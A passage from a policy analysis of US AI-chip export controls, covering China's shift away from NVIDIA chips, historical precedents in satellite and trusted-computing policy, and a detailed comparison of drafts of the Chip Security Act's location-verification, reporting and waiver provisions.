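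Later decisions have depended little on a chip's particular functions. In September 2025 the CAC reportedly told large internet companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA product designed for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips, a rule that excludes foreign chips whether or not they have a location check.

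The most plausible explanation is that industrial policy set the goal of chip independence, US restrictions on chip sales brought Chinese chipmakers customers and urgency, and the tracking proposals gave officials a security argument against the H20 when they were deciding whether to welcome it back. The proposals may also have convinced some buyers who had ignored the official preference for Chinese chips. Without the bill, Beijing would probably have discouraged the H20 anyway, perhaps some months later. This is a judgment about motives that nobody outside the Chinese government can check.

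Now that American chips have been displaced and there are no licensed sales, the easier licences that CNAS suggested for some Chinese customers would cover almost nothing. Export rules cannot make Huawei and its competitors put governance hardware in their own products, so the negotiators of any future treaty would have to persuade them to do it. Equipment outside the chip, which the treaty researchers favoured for other reasons, therefore looks more useful than it did when NVIDIA supplied nearly all of China's accelerators.

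### Satellites and trusted computing

Two earlier cases help to separate a buyer's response to denial from its response to distrust.

US satellite export controls are an example of denying access to technology. In 1999 the United States began to treat commercial satellites as munitions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), after a dispute over American companies helping China with rocket launches. Exporters then needed State Department approval for satellites and many of their parts. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, responded with "ITAR-free" satellites, which had none of the controlled American components, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. American manufacturers blamed the rules for lost sales, although demand for satellites also fell sharply after the telecoms bust. Congress allowed the government to relax the rules in 2013.

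The satellites advertised as ITAR-free contained American parts. Also in 2013, the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports, some of which had ended up in those satellites. The European company could draw on an experienced satellite industry, yet it still depended on American suppliers. A country building AI accelerators would have more foreign machines and materials to replace.

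In trusted computing, China developed its own version of a security chip that foreign suppliers were willing to sell it. The original, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), is a small chip that records a computer's start-up code and signs a report about it, much as attestation does on an H100. An industry group led by American companies wrote the TPM standard. Chinese authorities instead developed the Trusted Cryptography Module, published in 2007, which used Chinese encryption algorithms and kept approval of the cryptography under Chinese control. They did this mainly because of who controlled the TPM, and long before the chip war.

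The TPM dispute ended partly in cooperation. A later version of the standard let manufacturers include the Chinese algorithms, and in 2015 China voted to adopt it as an international standard. The analogy to AI chips is limited, since a TPM costs a dollar or so and any competent chip maker can produce one. But it suggests that Beijing may object less to attestation itself than to certificates that all trace back to an American company. A first-stage check that relied only on NVIDIA's keys would repeat the original mistake, which accepting keys from several countries might avoid.

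### Buyers in other countries

Most of American companies' remaining foreign customers are outside China, so distrust could cost the companies more there than in China. These customers do not have a government determined to replace NVIDIA, so their choices depend more on price, supply and how troublesome the American conditions are.

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened the conditions. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion, except when the customer is headquartered in the United States. The rule also covers data centres anywhere that rent significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units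 of total processing performance, a rating that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That equals about 760 H100s, at roughly 15,800 units each.

BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote access. The government's concern is real. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting NVIDIA chips to China (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

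Data centres in the region can apply for licences, give up their Chinese customers or buy other chips. Technopolis News warns that NVIDIA could lose customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to rival chip makers. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rule could cut NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress expects unfilled demand for newer chips to make up for the loss, which is plausible while customers still want more chips than NVIDIA can make.

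Few of those customers could switch to Chinese accelerators soon. Chinese factories already have more orders than they can fill, and in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips might break American export rules. The risk that they switch grows if Chinese output catches up with domestic demand around 2028 and Huawei starts looking for buyers abroad. Governments that had spent two years dealing with American licences and location checks might then consider its chips. Chatham House already advises middle powers to be careful about relying for their security on AI infrastructure they do not control, citing unpredictable American policy. A check that worked the same way every year could reassure such governments more than the alternating bans and approvals of 2025 and 2026.

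### Evidence that could separate the causes

Purchase records from outside China could help separate the effect of a check from the effect of export licences. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement will apply to GPU rental companies in every country except the United States, while the new licence requirement adds only five countries. A rental company in Japan or Germany with no Chinese customers will face the monitoring but no new licence. If such companies start buying fewer NVIDIA chips than similar firms in the United States, the monitoring is a likely reason. If only companies in Malaysia and Singapore cut back, the licences had the larger effect.

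The comparison would work best if the two measures began at different times. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. If NVIDIA started its requirement several months after that, researchers would have a period in which only the licences had changed.

For China, the most revealing event would be an American offer of a current chip at the normal price with no location function. If Beijing still refused, neither denial of chips nor tracking could be the present reason, though past denial might have hardened its policy. If Beijing accepted that chip but refused an otherwise identical one with a location check, distrust would explain the refusal. Washington is unlikely to make such an offer just to test this.

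Chinese procurement rules are easier to observe. A ban on chips with remote management would suggest a security concern, but the reported rule for state-funded data centres covers foreign chips in general, which suggests industrial policy. If Huawei added location reporting or remote licensing to the accelerators it sells abroad, that would suggest that Beijing can accept these functions when a Chinese company holds the keys, which would leave room for a treaty with shared control.

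## Two-step requirements in US rules and bills

The Chip Security Act, the tracking bill that China's internet regulator cited when it summoned NVIDIA in 2025, was close to becoming law in early December 2026. It would create a staged roadmap by requiring checks on exported AI chips within a year and a study of stronger checks a year after that. BIS had already tried to require location checks by regulation, but that attempt lasted four months.

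### The location condition in the Diffusion Framework

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended. The framework limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Companies could apply for special authorisations, some of which depended on verifying that the chips had not moved. This gave companies that wanted more chips a commercial reason to set up location checks.

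On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework, so there is no evidence of how companies would have met the condition or how often their checks would have failed. Regulations are quick to write because they don't need a vote in Congress, but a new administration can withdraw them just as quickly. Chip designers need to expect longer-lasting demand before they spend years developing governance hardware.

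### How the bill changed

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May, the day companies would have had to start complying with the framework. Senator Cotton had introduced the Senate version earlier that month. The bill would require companies such as NVIDIA to include location-verification technology in a chip before exporting it, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

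The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require mechanisms "that implement location verification" on every covered chip. Commerce then had a year from enactment to assess further mechanisms, according to PolicySoup's summary of the bill.

Drafters soon loosened these terms. In July 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed location checks as only one of several acceptable methods. An August draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), written for that year's defence bill, extended the first deadline from 180 days to one year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

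*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text and compares its deadlines with the original ones. Representative Bill Huizenga filed a longer version of the committee's text on 28 June as a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | May 2025, as introduced | March 2026, committee version | June 2026, Huizenga's amendment |
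|---|---|---|---|
| First checks due after enactment | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification | Audits, company statements, pings or others | Audits, company statements, pings or others |
| Reports of diversion or failed checks | Compulsory, within 180 days | Compulsory, within 1 year | Commerce may require them |
| Study of stronger methods due | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years, then yearly for three years |
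| If Commerce finds a stronger method appropriate | It must require the method within 2 years of the study | It may require the method within 2 years of the study | It may require the method within 2 years of the study |

The "attestations" in the bill are company statements, not the signed reports that chips produce. A company headquartered in the US, or another that Commerce considers reliable, would periodically confirm that it could account for all its chips. Commerce would also have to be satisfied that the American companies kept continuous control of their chips, including repair and disposal. This is a cheap option for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad, but it relies on the company vouching for itself.

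Commerce decides which methods to accept, and the June amendment allows them to vary by region and company. For example, Commerce could require pings from distributors in South-East Asia and accept statements from American cloud companies in Germany. Rehman points out that inspections are optional too, since any one of the listed methods can satisfy the law.

Under the June wording, Commerce could meet its duty without tagging any chips, but some supporters still describe the stricter bill. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, wrote three weeks before the committee vote that the act would require location verification mechanisms on advanced chips before export. Senator Elizabeth Warren said in December that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

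### Where the bill stands

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, its annual defence policy bill, every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. In July 2026 three export-control bills, the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, were set to be added to the Senate version, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

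Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first supported the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the bills needed to join the defence package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. That morning Scott opened a hearing at which senators questioned Jensen Huang, who had returned as NVIDIA's chief executive, about smuggling. Members of both parties also asked about the company's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

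On 4 December the final text was still unpublished, and Congress had not voted on it. The package will probably include the Chip Security Act, but this is not certain until the text appears. In 2025 NVIDIA, with White House support, lobbied to remove another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the final text probably still allows a choice of methods. The rest of this section uses the June amendment, the most detailed published text, and the final wording may differ.

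### Industry's objection and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

In November Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA had privately taken a different view. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), company representatives who worked with Foster on technical questions reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account.

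NVIDIA's own actions make Foster's account plausible, although he wants the bill to pass and a remark in a technical discussion does not commit a company to anything. NVIDIA would be unlikely to require rental companies abroad to use Fleet Intelligence if it could not get location data from chips in data centres. It announced a new team for national security and global intelligence along with that requirement, according to Martin.

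Of the association's three adjectives, "new" is fair, because nobody had used ping checks to enforce export controls. "Untested" is partly fair, since the published trials were small and their hosts cooperated. "Infeasible" is hard to defend as a description of the bill as it stood in March, because drafts had offered audits as an alternative to location verification for eight months. It fits the original text better, which set a 180-day limit and offered no alternative. The association also speaks for all its members, and a smaller chip designer without NVIDIA's software might find the work harder. Foster's account does not settle whether a check would work against an owner who interferes with it, which is a much harder problem than reporting a location.

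### The timetable

If the president signed the act in late December 2026 with the June wording, the schedule would be:

1. Commerce immediately begins to assess possible mechanisms, their costs and ways to encourage companies to adopt them.
2. By late July 2027 it reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose, with a roadmap for introducing them.
3. By late September 2027 it publishes proposed regulations.
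4. By late December 2027 it issues the final rule and requires a mechanism on exported chips.
5. By late December 2028 it completes a study of stronger mechanisms, and repeats the study each year until 2031.
6. Until late December 2030 it may require any stronger mechanism that the first study supports.

Officials have about three months between the proposed regulations and the final rule to collect comments and revise the text. They must also work out how the rule can apply in countries whose privacy or data laws restrict what companies may send abroad.

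Two phrases limit what the first stage can require. Mechanisms must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so the first rule could not rely on a better check that engineers finished in 2027. The duty also applies only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, so if the department recommended little in July 2027, it could require little in December. The committee's version set a higher standard, "to the maximum extent practicable".

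The rule would cover chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It apparently would not cover a chip that arrived in Malaysia in 2025 and stays with the same owner, so it would lose much of the advantage of a first-stage check. NVIDIA's requirement for rental companies could cover some of those older chips, because it applies to customers rather than shipments.

### Registers, reports and a missing operator

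The act would give Commerce several tools that could outlast any particular check. Commerce could verify the ownership and location of chips already abroad, and keep a register of covered chips with their locations and current users. Designers, manufacturers, distributors and the companies that guard the chips would have to supply information for the register. The register would support both location checks and later operating licences, and would remain useful if someone defeated the first mechanism.

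But Commerce would not have to keep the register. Rehman objects to this because the records would help enforce export controls now and could help verify a treaty later. The objection is sound, since CSET's plan depends on such a record. A register would still be a weak basis for a treaty, because the act does not apply to chips inside the United States.

Reporting duties weakened between drafts. The committee's version required exporters to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden destinations. Under the June amendment, the final rule "may include" such a duty. Without that duty, BIS might know that companies had installed a mechanism but not know the results.

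The yearly studies could be the most useful addition because each must estimate what it would cost to tamper with chips or get around the checks at scale. Officials need that estimate to judge whether cheating is worthwhile, and nobody has published a good one. The studies must also compare each method's cost, its effect on chip performance and any new security flaws it might create. Commerce must send the main report to congressional committees in unclassified form but can put sensitive details in a classified annex.

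None of the text sets up a body to run the checks. The definition of a ping check mentions "a trusted landmark server", but the act does not say who would run it. Commerce could leave the job to NVIDIA or follow CSET's advice and certify an independent operator. If Commerce did nothing, Fleet Intelligence would probably become the standard.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) suggests that the government would do little of this work itself. The office expects the committee's version to add the equivalent of 10 full-time staff at BIS, at an average of $240,000 each a year, to write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. It puts the cost at $12 million between 2026 and 2031, or roughly $2 million a year, which is less than the lowest estimate for running a landmark network, $2.5 million. Companies would presumably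 pay for the checks.

Staff would also have to investigate alarms. If monthly checks on 100,000 chips produced 100 false alarms, each of the 10 new staff would have 10 to follow up every month, on top of their other work.

### A second stage that Commerce may skip

The June amendment does not require a move to purpose-built governance hardware. Its "enhanced" mechanisms could include hardware, because the act's definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security. If a study identifies improvements, Commerce must develop incentives for companies to adopt them, but it can choose whether to require them. The original bill would have made Commerce require any improvements it judged appropriate.

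Changing "must" to "may" seems to turn the two-year limit on that decision from a deadline for action into an expiry date, after which Commerce would lose this particular power. The department could still use its general export-control authority, which the act does not limit. It is unclear whether each yearly study would start a new two-year period. If so, the power could last until the end of 2033.

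The act also does not direct the Commerce Department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a device work only in certain places). These clauses do not prohibit such rules, but a future secretary who wanted operating licences or security blocks could not claim that Congress had ordered them.

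The act also would not require Commerce to stop accepting an audit or ping system that a yearly study had shown to be ineffective, although the studies are meant to identify improvements. Commerce could amend its rule through the normal process, but companies that had paid for the old system would object. Burga's proposal would at least let BIS revoke a certificate.

Commerce could also drop the requirements altogether. It may waive any of them if it finds, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, that three conditions hold:

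- the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness;
- they are inconsistent with national security;
- other export-control powers have not solved the problems that a sufficient volume of foreign chips without the mechanisms has caused.

It must give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. Commerce would also assess the competitiveness of foreign AI chips every year.

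These provisions nearly write the lock-in hypothesis into law. If buyers turned to Chinese chips to avoid American checks, the assessments might show it, and the waiver would allow a retreat from the requirements. That protects American sales, but it also gives chip makers another reason to doubt that a governance hardware requirement would last.

The reports to Congress must include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that have a security mechanism. The first report is due after 210 days, about five months before companies have to install anything, so officials could recommend easier exports based on a check with no operating record. The yearly reports on enhanced mechanisms must also include any such recommendations, and by then there would be some evidence of how well the checks work. Commerce could greatly reduce the risk of approving sales that the check does not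 justify by waiting for the first yearly report. The AI Overwatch Act would limit the damage for the most powerful chips, at least for China and for 18 months.

### Deadlines and inspections

Rehman mainly objects that the deadlines are too long. Rehman has no legal training and calls the post "not deeply researched", but comparing the two texts does show delays. The first checks could arrive as late as December 2027, and stronger mechanisms could take four years, compared with a limit of three years in the original bill.

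Models of chip growth give a rough estimate of the effect of delay. If the stock of exported chips doubles every nine months, moving the first deadline from 180 days to a year leaves about 60 per cent more chips outside the rule on the day it begins (2^(185/274) ≈ 1.6). Waiting another year for stronger mechanisms would make the share of chips without them about 2.5 times as large at any later date (2^(12/9)), provided that every new chip had them once the requirement began.

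Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, extended the deadlines. The association's March 2026 statement cannot have caused the first extension, because the August 2025 draft already allowed one year, but earlier lobbying might have.

The technology probably doesn't need a year. Burga would have accepted applications for location-checked chips after 60 days, and NVIDIA's tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Consultation, which the act requires at almost every step, takes much of the time, but it might catch mistakes that would otherwise become permanent, such as a rule that offline data centres could not follow. The deadlines are upper limits, and Rehman urges Americans to press Commerce to finish sooner. That is reasonable, although an agency with 10 extra staff may well need the full time.

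A later deadline is easier to defend for the second stage. CNAS estimated that the engineering would take up to four years, and Ansari warned that laws requiring hardware that does not exist would damage regulators' credibility. A mandatory 2029 deadline could have forced Commerce to either approve an immature design or announce that no mechanism was appropriate. The drafters could have kept pressure on Commerce without that risk by requiring it to explain publicly whenever it declined a mechanism its own study had recommended.

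The second complaint is about the word "periodic", which the act uses to describe on-site audits. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because an operator that knows the date has time to hide a violation. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits alongside scheduled ones. Rehman is right about good practice, but the act does not rule out such inspections, since "periodic" does not have to mean predictable. Commerce could write surprise visits into its rule. It could also use the open category of "various other mechanisms" for methods such as the IAPS proposal that owners send in randomly chosen chips.

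Flexibility also has advantages over a stricter statute. Audits can cover data centres that stay off the internet, which pings cannot reach. If researchers discover a serious flaw in one method, Commerce can change its rule without a new law from Congress. CSET likewise recommended letting companies try different methods before BIS considers a single standard. But that sequence depends on someone comparing the results and acting on them, and the act requires only the comparison.

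According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with verification before a chip could connect. The Chip Security Act does not cover operating licences. Foster's bill would probably need the register that Commerce may or may not build.
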